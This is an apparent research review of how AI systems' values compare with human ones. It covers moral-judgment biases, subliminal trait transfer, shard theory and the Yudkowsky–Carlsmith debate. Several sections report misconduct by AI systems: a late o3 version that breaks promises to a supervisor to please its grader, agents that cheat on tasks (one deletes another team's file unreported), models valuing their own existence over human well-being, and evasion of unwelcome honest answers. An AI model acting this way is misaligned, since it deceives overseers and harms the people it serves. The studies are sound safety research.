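A model that answered at random would say "yes" to both as often as "no" to both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore clearly leans towards "no", while Grok 4.3 is inconsistent but doesn't lean much either way.

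These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas that divided a panel of AI-simulated philosophers. On a random sample of the original dilemmas, the average rate for the five models they added later, including Claude and Grok, was 7.5% rather than 16.6%. The models also had to answer in one word. When the eight models in the main test reasoned step by step first, their average rate of double "no" answers fell from 30% to 14%, although double "yes" answers rose from 6% to 14%. The study had no human respondents, so it can't show whether people would be more consistent. Because "no" always meant doing nothing, the results also can't distinguish a habit of saying "no" from a preference for inaction.

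### Emotional wording

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to descriptions of everyday conduct. For example, they described someone "buying a purebred puppy from a breeder" while feeling joy or remorse. Seven models rated how acceptable each act was, from 1 to 7. For 4,678 situations on which people tend to disagree, positive emotions raised a model's average rating by up to 1.21 points and negative ones lowered it by up to 1.15. On a second set of questions about what people deserve, emotional wording reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases. Smaller models shifted more than larger ones.

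For comparison, four people rated 100 of the situations. Their average rating was 3.82 without an emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang conclude that people, unlike models, don't shift systematically, but four people are too few to support that. GPT-5.1's ratings shifted slightly less than those of one of the four. That person's ratings rose by 0.31 with positive emotions and fell by 0.26 with negative ones, while GPT-5.1's rose by 0.12 and fell by 0.24 on the full set.

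Some shift may also be reasonable. Remorse about an act is evidence that the person recognizes a problem with it, and remorse raised the models' ratings even though it is a negative emotion. The most worrying shifts are those of more than a point in small models such as Qwen-3-8B, which are hard to explain this way. Steering emotion vectors inside Claude also changed its choices, so emotion may affect models through both their wording and their internal activity. Saim and Jiang did not examine internal activity in the models they tested.

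### Consistent preferences and forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked a broader question: do a model's preferences form a single consistent ranking? They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and made 23 models choose between pairs. They then fitted a model in which each outcome *x* has an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

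Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this scheme better. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%.

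A model can rank values consistently without ranking them as people do or as people would want. Mazeika and colleagues report that some models value their own existence more than human well-being. That would be alarming in an assistant, but many people also put their own lives ahead of strangers' lives, so selfishness alone doesn't make a model's values unlike human ones.

These results may depend heavily on the form of the question. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't express indifference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate when a model could choose indifference. They also gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the models' answers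 by more than the typical difference between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) changed models' moral judgments by relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". This sensitivity to labels is a reason for caution about many earlier comparisons, including those based on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models and found that the commercial models and the larger open ones came relatively close to human preferences. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that models' preferences differed from people's, sometimes very strongly, and that the differences varied with the language of the question.

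Models still show some consistency in a better test, where they choose between real tasks instead of imaginary outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences with fewer cycles, though the choices were still forced.

One of those preferences, shared by all 20 models, was to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The effect was 310 points on a chess-style rating scale, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Many honest people also dislike giving bad news. But a model that can choose its work might leave people without the truths they most need, even if it never says anything false.

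### Stated values and actual choices

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports that the stated values of six models matched their actions poorly, and that how closely they matched varied with culture and topic.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, measured the gap between the values a model states and the values its advice favours. For each of 4,941 everyday dilemmas, they asked GPT-4o which of Schwartz's ten values the advice should encourage or discourage, and then had it advise the person. A second system judged which values the advice favoured. They repeated the test with three other models on a sample of about 500 dilemmas. On that sample, agreement between stated values and advice ranged from 0.44 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random labels would score about 0.30.

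Reasoning before answering lowered agreement by about 0.04 in three of the four models and raised it by 0.02 in Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o often included achievement or power in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice, but it was more likely to keep security.

The scoring method partly explains the low scores. If a model says that advice should encourage benevolence and then gives advice that doesn't mention it, Rakshit and colleagues score the advice as neutral and count a mismatch. A sensible human adviser would rarely mention ten values in one reply either. They compared the models with random labels rather than with human advisers, so it is unclear whether people would do better.

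Mahajan and colleagues show that the gap between the values a model states and those its choices imply can depend heavily on which answers are allowed. They had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract, then inferred each model's ranking of the values from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the abstract questions allowed "equal" or "it depends", the models chose one of these at least 48% of the time. Dropping those answers left only the firmer preferences and raised the correlation between the two rankings from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas reduced the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained.

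So models may have some firm priorities and many weak ones, which is probably true of people too. A more telling difference is in how they respond to reminders of their values. Oyserman reports that people's values don't influence their actions when those values aren't salient, which suggests that reminders should help people act on their values. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own ranking of values into its instructions, this didn't reliably help, and Claude models' choices matched their stated rankings less well than before.

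### Whose priorities

A model could weigh values much as people do and still favour the priorities of one group. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports 2021 tests of an early version of GPT-3, which had received little post-training and whose training text was more than 93% English. The researchers asked it to summarize laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. It turned Australia's firearms policy into a threat to liberty, a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice that relied on gender stereotypes, and Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal into a case for controlling immigration. It summarized United Nations documents more faithfully, perhaps because their drafters had sought wording that many countries could accept.

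These are selected cases, and GPT-3 was weak enough that some of its errors may simply have been bad summaries. Still, the mistake about firearms moved the text towards a view that is much more common in the United States than in Australia. This skew is within the human range, but it means the model shares some people's values more than others'.

Later models have a different fault. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models were asked to represent various countries, their answers clustered near the middle on nearly all of six cultural dimensions and differed markedly from survey data. This is a failure to know other people's values, which is different from having the wrong priorities. Saim and Jiang also cite a 2026 study by Giuseppe Russo and colleagues in which models relied on a narrower set of moral values than people did and agreed with people least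 where people disagreed most. A model that always gave the majority answer would behave in roughly this way.

### Values in real conversations

Invented dilemmas may differ from what people bring to a chatbot. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues randomly sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's reply required judgment rather than mainly facts, and had Claude label the values in each. It identified 3,307 distinct values in the assistant's replies, most often helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

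Unlike laboratory tests, records of real conversations capture situations that nobody designed. In these records, the values Claude expressed varied with the task. "Healthy boundaries" was especially common in advice about relationships, for example, and "historical accuracy" in answers about controversial events. The records also include conflicts between values. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when a request seemed likely to break Anthropic's rules, and it then tended to express values such as preventing harm.

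But conversations are poor evidence about priorities. Users choose the topics, so the frequency of "professionalism" may reflect how many people want help with work more than how much weight the model gives it. Cheung and colleagues exposed the bias towards "no" by asking the same question again with one detail changed, which nobody does in these conversations. The record also can't be used to compare Claude with people, because the researchers inferred Claude's values from its choices but counted users' values only when users stated them.

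Having Claude label its own conduct is also risky. Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, so gross errors are unlikely. But a label such as "honesty" describes only the reply, not why the model gave it.

### Data, post-training or the network

When a model weighs values differently from people, the cause could be skewed training text, the developer's post-training or something in the network itself. Most of the studies above tested finished chatbots, where all three are present.

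Cheung and colleagues most clearly separate the effects of post-training from those of architecture and pretraining. In their fourth study, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which had received further training on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and towards "no". All three had the same architecture and pretraining, so these weren't enough to produce the biases. Centaur's results suggest that whether further training produces them depends on its content. This is good evidence that Meta's post-training caused the biases in this model, though other developers may have introduced the same biases in other ways. Rakshit and colleagues also suspect that post-training causes models to drop self-interested values from their advice, but they did not compare models before and after it.

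The GPT-3 tests suggest that the cultural skew came from the training data instead, because it was there before extensive post-training. A transformer would be unlikely to favour American views on guns regardless of the text it learned from. A stricter test would be to train the same network on text from another culture and see whether the skew changed, but Johnson and colleagues could not do this.

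The evidence for a cause in the network is weaker. Lee and colleagues found that larger models in the same family had less omission bias, with double "no" answers falling from 49.1% in the smaller Llama to 11.0% in the larger one. They note, however, that the two models may also differ in their training. Wang and colleagues found that models from different developers share preferences that training goals don't obviously explain, such as a dislike of tedious tasks, which developers often reward models for completing. The network could cause this dislike, but so could the training text, since people often complain about tedious work online.

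*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* notes that models often amplify human biases, and that this may start with biases in the training data. Part of the amplification may simply come from how researchers select a model's answers. Suppose a network learns that 60% of people would say "no" to a question and gives "no" a probability of 0.6. Researchers often set a model to produce its most probable answer, as Khan, Mahajan and Rakshit and their colleagues all did. The model then outputs "no" every time, even though it has learned the human split exactly.

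## Given the same data, do the learner's design and training change its values?

A learner's values come from its data, starting state, architecture and training objective. An animal's starting state is whatever its genes have built by birth, including its body and innate drives, while a language model's is its weights at the start of a given stage of training. Changing one of these four factors can alter the effect of another, so there may be no fact about what share of the learner's values comes from each. Researchers can still change one factor, hold the others as steady as possible, and see whether the system behaves differently.

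### Other animals in human homes

Wolves and dogs are close relatives, so raising both among people is a fair test of what upbringing can do. *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs* (Salomons et al., 2021) compared 44 dog puppies with 37 wolf pups between 5 and 18 weeks old. People cared for the wolf pups almost around the clock, fed them by hand and slept beside them. The dog puppies lived mostly with their mothers and littermates and had much less contact with people.

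In one test, a person hid food in one of two bowls and gave a clue, such as pointing at the right one. Seventeen of 31 dog puppies chose correctly more often than chance, but none of 26 wolf pups did. The dog puppies were also about 30 times more likely to approach a stranger. The two groups did about equally well on tests of memory and impulse control, so the difference wasn't simply one of general intelligence.

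If experience alone made an animal interested in people, the wolves should have been more interested than the dogs. But this is evidence about sociability, which is at most one source of values such as kindness. Dogs and wolves also differ in several ways at once, including their drives, their senses and how fast they mature. And pups raised the same way may not get the same data, because a pup that avoids strangers learns less about them.

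In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months beside their son Donald, who was ten months old at the start. They dressed, fed and talked to both in the same way. Gua was quicker than Donald to obey some spoken requests and to eat with a spoon, but she never learned to speak. Donald began to copy the bark she gave for food. One ape and one child can't show how much species matters in general, and Gua's failure to speak may reflect a chimpanzee's control of its voice more than what she cared about.

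Some patients who suffered prefrontal damage in infancy grew up to steal and lie despite having attentive parents, so an upbringing that produces ordinary values in one brain may not produce them in another.

### Innate social drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, thinks human values grow out of innate social drives. In his account, the cortex learns nearly everything from experience, while older parts of the brain supply built-in rewards. Genes can't build a drive for anything as abstract as high status, because the brain has no such concept until the cortex learns it. They have to build something cruder that attaches to concepts as the child learns them.

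One drive Byrnes proposes makes it rewarding when another person feels positively towards us. As a child learns what people admire and despise, this drive could lead her to follow norms, want credit and avoid blame. Later it could produce pride, which can hold someone to a principle even when everyone nearby scorns it. A shopkeeper might have learned honesty through her parents' approval, and now run after a customer to return his change even when nobody is watching. Byrnes calls the neuroscience behind this a sketch, so the details may well be wrong. The broader claim that children are born wanting company and approval is much less controversial.

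A network that learns only to predict has no such drive, and Byrnes doubts that adding a signal would be enough to give it one. If engineers trained a network to predict the next moment of a video of family life, and gave it an internal signal meaning "I am hungry", the network would learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help predict the video. The network would output "I'm hungry" when the people on screen were likely to say it, and never because it needed food. The same would be true of a signal for loneliness or shame.

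### The case for data over design

Scott Viteri's *Nature < Nurture for AIs* argues instead that, for a capable enough AI, the training data and training procedure matter more than the transistors, gradient descent and the transformer architecture.

Viteri's main reason is that only a small range of minds works well. Accurate image networks tend to form the same features, such as detectors for curves. Values are built out of concepts. Even a machine that wanted only paperclips would need the concept of a paperclip. Whatever makes concepts converge might therefore make values converge too. Viteri expects that if octopuses had invented the transformer, they would have had reasonably human values by then, because they would have needed chip factories, worldwide supply chains and some way of setting prices, which all require a lot of cooperation between strangers.

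The octopus argument doesn't show that cooperation within a group leads to human values or to peace with outsiders, a gap Viteri partly admits. A civilization devoted to paperclips could also cooperate well internally, and human armies do so while fighting one another. Shared concepts don't guarantee shared values either, because two networks with the same concept of honesty can act on it in opposite ways. Viteri also thinks an AI may become powerful before the pressure to cooperate has had time to shape its values, so the argument is a poor reason to rely on convergence.

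Byrnes objected that surroundings can't do much without the right kind of learner, since a rock raised in a loving human family would just sit there. When Viteri replied that the claim was about AI, not rocks, Byrnes described an AI that wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard, then spends ten years training with AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. This AI has the same loving family a child would have, but it learns only chess. Byrnes argued that children learn to get on with other children mostly because they want to play with them, and that this desire comes from their brains.

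This defeats the claim that a human childhood is enough for any learner. Viteri accepts that a programmer has to put something in, but thinks a little will be enough. One suggestion is to let several language models exchange messages while each continues to learn from its own texts. A model that communicated honestly would get useful information in return, so it would benefit from honesty. Byrnes points out that such models would already be trained on internet text, whereas a child who had only ever met her mother would still learn to hold a conversation. Another difficulty is that a fraudster who repays small debts is also honest because it benefits him, and he stops when the other person has nothing more to offer.

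Viteri and Byrnes disagree partly about words. Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, while Byrnes counts a child's built-in rewards as nature. A language model's rewards are chosen by its developer, so they are a little like genes and a little like parenting. Viteri and Byrnes could both accept that rewards shape values, and neither argument depends on what the learner is made of.

### Shard theory

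Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who developed shard theory, take a position between these two. They agree with Byrnes that the brain has an innate reward system. In their view, a reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, making them more likely in similar situations. A value is a bundle of these learned tendencies, which they call a shard. A child praised for telling the truth about a broken cup may form a shard that activates whenever she is tempted to hide something.

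In this theory, design affects values indirectly, through the learner's innate rewards and abilities. A child with a dog's brain and a dog's innate rewards would grow up to love different foods. If she had human rewards but only a dog's abilities, she may never learn to read, and so never come to value reading. Once two learners have the same rewards and abilities, the remaining differences in their design should hardly matter. One version of the claim is that a transformer and a convolutional network, if both were large enough, would form similar values from the same data in the same order.

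Shard theory is consistent with the wolf pup evidence, because wolves and dogs plausibly differ in how rewarding they find people. The prediction about transformers is more useful because it is testable, but nobody seems to have tested it. Researchers comparing network designs have so far studied concepts of objects and facts.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes a more formal case for nurture. It proves that, in an unchanging environment, a certain kind of learner will come to perform an act in each situation as often as humans reward it there. If they reward it 70% of the time, for example, the learner's rate goes to 0.7. The loss from remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of generations, so the learner's initial expectations matter less and less.

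But a fraudster in the same environment could converge on the same behaviour, so the theorem is about acting on a value rather than caring about it. It also assumes the rewards continue.

Byrnes's best point still holds. People with social drives wrote the text that models learn from, and a model can copy what those drives produced without having the drives. For example, it can learn that decent people return overpayments, and it may return one if it controls a shop's account. The copy should be most reliable in situations like those people have written about. In a new situation, a person's drives would still respond to a friend's disappointment or a stranger's distress, while the model would have only the pattern it learned. Whether that pattern is enough depends on how well it generalizes and what later training adds.

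### The same numbers, a different starting network

Experiments on networks can separate factors that occur together in animals. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning in a paper later published in *Nature*. As Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* explains, they gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and the student named the owl when asked for its favourite animal. Teachers that gave malicious answers made their students more likely to do so too, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect appeared only when the two networks were very similar, for example versions of the same base model (the network that pretraining produces).

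Gradient descent explains this effect. Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*. Its tendency to favour owls is *a* + 2*b*, and its tendency to write the number 7 is 3*a* + *b*. Training the teacher to like owls moves its weights in the direction that raises the owl tendency fastest, which is (1, 2). A small step adds 0.1 to *a* and 0.2 to *b*. This raises the owl tendency by 0.5 and, as a side effect, raises the number tendency by 0.5.

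The student starts with the same weights and learns only to match the teacher's number tendency. Gradient descent moves its weights in the direction (3, 1), and it reaches the target after a change of (0.15, 0.05). That change also raises its owl tendency by 0.25, half the teacher's gain.

More generally, let **g** be the direction that raises the owl tendency fastest, **h** the direction that raises the number tendency fastest, and *s* the size of the teacher's step. The teacher's number tendency changes by *s*(**g**·**h**). When the student matches it, the student's owl tendency changes by

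*s*(**g**·**h**)² / (**h**·**h**).

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait. In a real network, **g** and **h** depend on the current weights. A student that starts from different weights has its own directions, **g**′ and **h**′, and the product (**g**·**h**)(**g**′·**h**′), which can have either sign, replaces the square. If the student's owl tendency were *a* − 4*b*, matching the teacher's numbers would lower it by 0.05. The argument covers small steps, and real training takes many, so it helps explain the effect but doesn't guarantee it.

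*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also explains that the link between owls and certain numbers is close to an accident of the teacher's weights, and that only a network with the same accidental associations can link the numbers back to owls.

Several attempts to pass traits between different base models have failed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained OLMo on numbers from Qwen and Qwen on numbers from OLMo, and neither model acquired the other's preference for cats, dogs or tigers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a teacher's skill at counting letters partly passed to a student with the same base model. A student with a different base, from the Nemotron family, scored 9.8% before the same kind of training and 9.5% after it.

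The rule has exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia and OLMo models. They counted how often a student trained on numbers generated by a biased teacher favoured the teacher's preferred animal more than every comparison student did. The last column of the table shows the typical increase in the animal's probability in those cases, in percentage points.

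| Teacher and student | Students that beat every comparison | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, so a shared starting point isn't necessary, but the effect is far weaker without one. Sharing initial weights isn't sufficient for the full effect either, since training on the same text in a different order cut the typical gain from 35.3 points to 6.0. Among the OLMo models, sharing the training text helped slightly more than sharing the initial weights. The effect seems to depend on the state of the network after pretraining, which depends on both the initial weights and the training text.

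Some of the weaker transfer probably doesn't need matching weights. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, at the same frequencies as the teacher's. These random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

How long a student has been pretrained can also affect whether it acquires a teacher's preferences. In a related experiment, where students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, a Pythia model at 2,000 steps of pretraining could pass on a preference for bears to students pretrained for longer, but it acquired almost nothing from teachers pretrained for longer.

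Subliminal learning is evidence that data can affect two networks differently, but the traits it passes on are far from human values. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies with animal-loving teachers can't distinguish whether the student acquires the liking or the animal just becomes more salient to it. The trait can also be very fragile.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, under an instruction that said "You are ChatGPT". Up to 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned wolves with that instruction, but fewer than 1% did with Qwen's standard instruction. The effect also vanished when they trained all of a network's weights instead of a small add-on, though Tang and colleagues did produce it in Pythia by training all the weights.

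People and language models don't share initial weights, so a person's values are unlikely to reach a model through hidden patterns of this kind. They have to come through the text's meaning, and that kind of transfer seems less restricted. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different families of models through ordinary prose, even after filtering.

### The same network, more reinforcement learning

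Changing which behavior is rewarded in training has a clearer effect on conduct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The versions had the same architecture and pretraining but differed in how much reinforcement learning they had been through.

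A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work in training. A model that tries to score well with its grader behaves just like one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

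An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues found evidence against the possibility that later versions simply absorb documents better. They ran similar tests on coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Later versions sided more with the grader over users or developers, but the results changed comparatively little across versions when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities.

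The late version kept its promise most of the time only when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so in this setting it fails the test for caring about honesty. The experiment can't show whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, because the measure doesn't distinguish between the two. The results also don't describe the version of o3 that people used, which had further training.

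The finding may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two training runs differ in many ways, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

### Why unrewarded traits spread

Nobody at OpenAI set out to reward thinking about the grader. Biologists have a formula for how a trait can spread without being the thing that selection favours. Let *z* be 1 for an answer that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and let *w* be the reward for the answer. If answers become more or less common in proportion to their reward, the trait's share changes by

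Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*,

where Cov is the covariance and the bars mark averages. This is the selection part of the Price equation. Suppose half of a model's attempts involve guessing what the grader wants, and those attempts earn 0.8 on average while the others earn 0.6. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 and the average reward is 0.7, so the share rises by about 0.07, from 50% to 57%, in one round.

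*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a simple simulation in which the reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, and a separate trait had no effect on it. The trait still spread when it tended to appear in actions with that quality, and died out when it tended to appear in actions without it. If no action showed the trait at the start, it could not spread. The result therefore depends on the starting state as well as the training objective, because reinforcement learning works on behaviour that a model already produces at least occasionally. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern, which is another reason a model's habits before reinforcement learning matter.

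Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because a trick for passing one kind of test earns reward only on that kind, while working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on all of them. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

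The same mechanism could spread good traits. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the improvement carried over to new subjects and to general tests of alignment, and the model also resisted prompts that asked it to play a bad character. The same rewards had a much weaker effect when training started from other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training examples weren't good enough for the newer models, or that those models had less room to improve.

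### Similar models, different developers

Comparisons between finished products cover many more models but control for far fewer differences between them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

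| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these are language models that run on digital chips and learned from large amounts of human text. Behavior can evidently vary enormously between models on the same kind of hardware, so a high rate of cheating in one model is poor evidence about how silicon affects behavior.

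The cause of the variation is much harder to identify. The models differ in size, training text, ability and post-training, and developers publish little about these differences. Two Google models are at 8.0% and 62.8%, so the developer explains only part of the variation. Post-training is a plausible cause, given the o3 results, but the tracker can't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

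The figures are also rough. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank are meaningless. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. Cheating rates also depend on how cheating is defined. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

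Neither measure includes people doing the same tasks, so the tracker compares honesty only among models. A rate of 4% might be better or worse than that of human programmers working alone.

### What nobody has varied alone

The evidence that the substrate affects how a system acts on values is strongest for the learning process. More reinforcement learning changed the conditions under which o3 kept its promises, and Meta's post-training gave Llama a bias towards inaction that the pretrained network lacked. The starting state also matters, at least for the transfer of small preferences through unrelated data and for how much a given set of rewards can change the system. All these effects are on conduct, though the o3 experiment also provides evidence about what the conduct depended on.

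Researchers have changed the architecture while keeping the data fixed and compared the resulting concepts, but apparently not the resulting values. The transfer between Pythia and OLMo comes closest to comparing values, but those models also differ in size and training text. A proper test would train a transformer and a Mamba model on the same text in the same order, give both the same post-training, and then present them with conflicts between honesty and kindness that were not in their training.

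For material, no comparable test exists, because living and silicon learners have always differed in everything else as well.

Innate drives may be the most important gap, because Byrnes's argument depends on them. Animal studies vary drives together with the rest of the genome, and language models have none to vary. An experiment could train two copies of one network on the same text. One copy would also have a built-in reward that responded to signs of other people's distress or pleasure, and could act in ways that affected them. If Byrnes is right, the two copies should give similar answers about kindness but treat people differently in situations the text never described. If they treated people alike even in those situations, the text would have produced more of the drives' effects than Byrnes expects.

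## Does understanding human values make a system care about them?

A model can learn from text what kindness is and still lack whatever makes a kind person act kindly. AI safety researchers sometimes describe this gap with the phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care". People can have the same gap, as when a fraudster understands what his victims value but doesn't care about it. Researchers disagree about how much an AI system's understanding of human values makes it more likely to share them.

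### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it raises the chance very little. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would wipe out humanity if developers built it with anything like current methods. On the book's website, in *If AIs are trained on human data…*, they agree that human text makes human concepts more salient to an AI. Their reasons for thinking this isn't enough come to roughly this:

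1. Training on human text gives an AI human concepts, such as kindness.
2. What drives the AI is whatever internal machinery happened to produce rewarded behaviour in training.
3. Many different drives could produce that behaviour, and very few of them amount to caring about kindness in the way people do.
4. So human text makes it only slightly more likely that the AI will care about kindness as people do.

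Yudkowsky and Soares often support step 2 with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them desires for sex, sugar and fat, and satisfying these desires used to lead to descendants. Contraception and ice cream later showed that the desires were never for reproduction itself. An AI's drives might likewise match what its developers want only until it has new options.

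For step 3, they compare training to monkeys at typewriters. Monkeys are astronomically more likely to type the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typos corrected, than the complete works of Shakespeare, but they still won't produce either. The comparison shows that a huge improvement in the odds can be worthless, but not that the improvement from human text is, because monkeys type at random, while gradient descent moves a network towards the behaviour that developers reward.

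Yudkowsky and Soares also point to chatbots that seem to keep psychotic users psychotic, which nobody intended. This is good evidence that training can produce harmful habits. It is weaker evidence that the drives behind those habits are alien, because human flatterers also tell unwell people what they want to hear, and training on ratings encourages flattery.

In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a model to imitate kind people need not make it kind, just as an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. The example works because being drunk requires alcohol in the blood, which imitation doesn't supply. It is less clear whether kindness also requires something that imitation can't supply. As with simulated fairness, the objection is stronger against the claim that the model cares than against the claim that it will act kindly,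 unless the imitation fails in new situations.

### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works on Claude's values at Anthropic, replied in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), shortly before he joined the company. By "human-like" motives he means motives built from human concepts, so a machine that wanted only paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would count. An AI could therefore have human-like motives in this sense without sharing human values.

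Carlsmith's first argument is that a language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean in pretraining, before developers start rewarding it for being honest and helpful, so its motives can form around those concepts. Evolution could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness directly, because nobody had that concept until recently. Carlsmith accepts that a system can have a concept without being moved by it, so he claims only that learning concepts early makes human-like motives more likely. This difference in timing is an important weakness in the comparison with evolution, but what a system pursues still depends on its rewards, as it did in the experiment with 50 actions.

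His second argument is that good behaviour in new situations is evidence too. In 2023 many people took the hostile outbursts of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign that AI is hard to align with human values. Suppose someone who thinks alignment is hard expects an incident like that in a given year with 80% probability, and someone who thinks it is easy expects one with 40% probability. An incident should then double the odds that alignment is hard. But a year without one should cut those odds to a third of what they were, because the chance of such a year is 20% if the first person is right and 60% if the second is.

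A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends Yudkowsky and Soares on this point, arguing that they were already pessimistic and that the bad incidents hardly changed their minds. They also expect a system that wants only reward to behave well while people can control it, so they learn little from good behaviour. This is consistent, but if both views predict good behaviour from today's models, that behaviour can't count against the pessimists, and they can't use bad behaviour to persuade anyone else.

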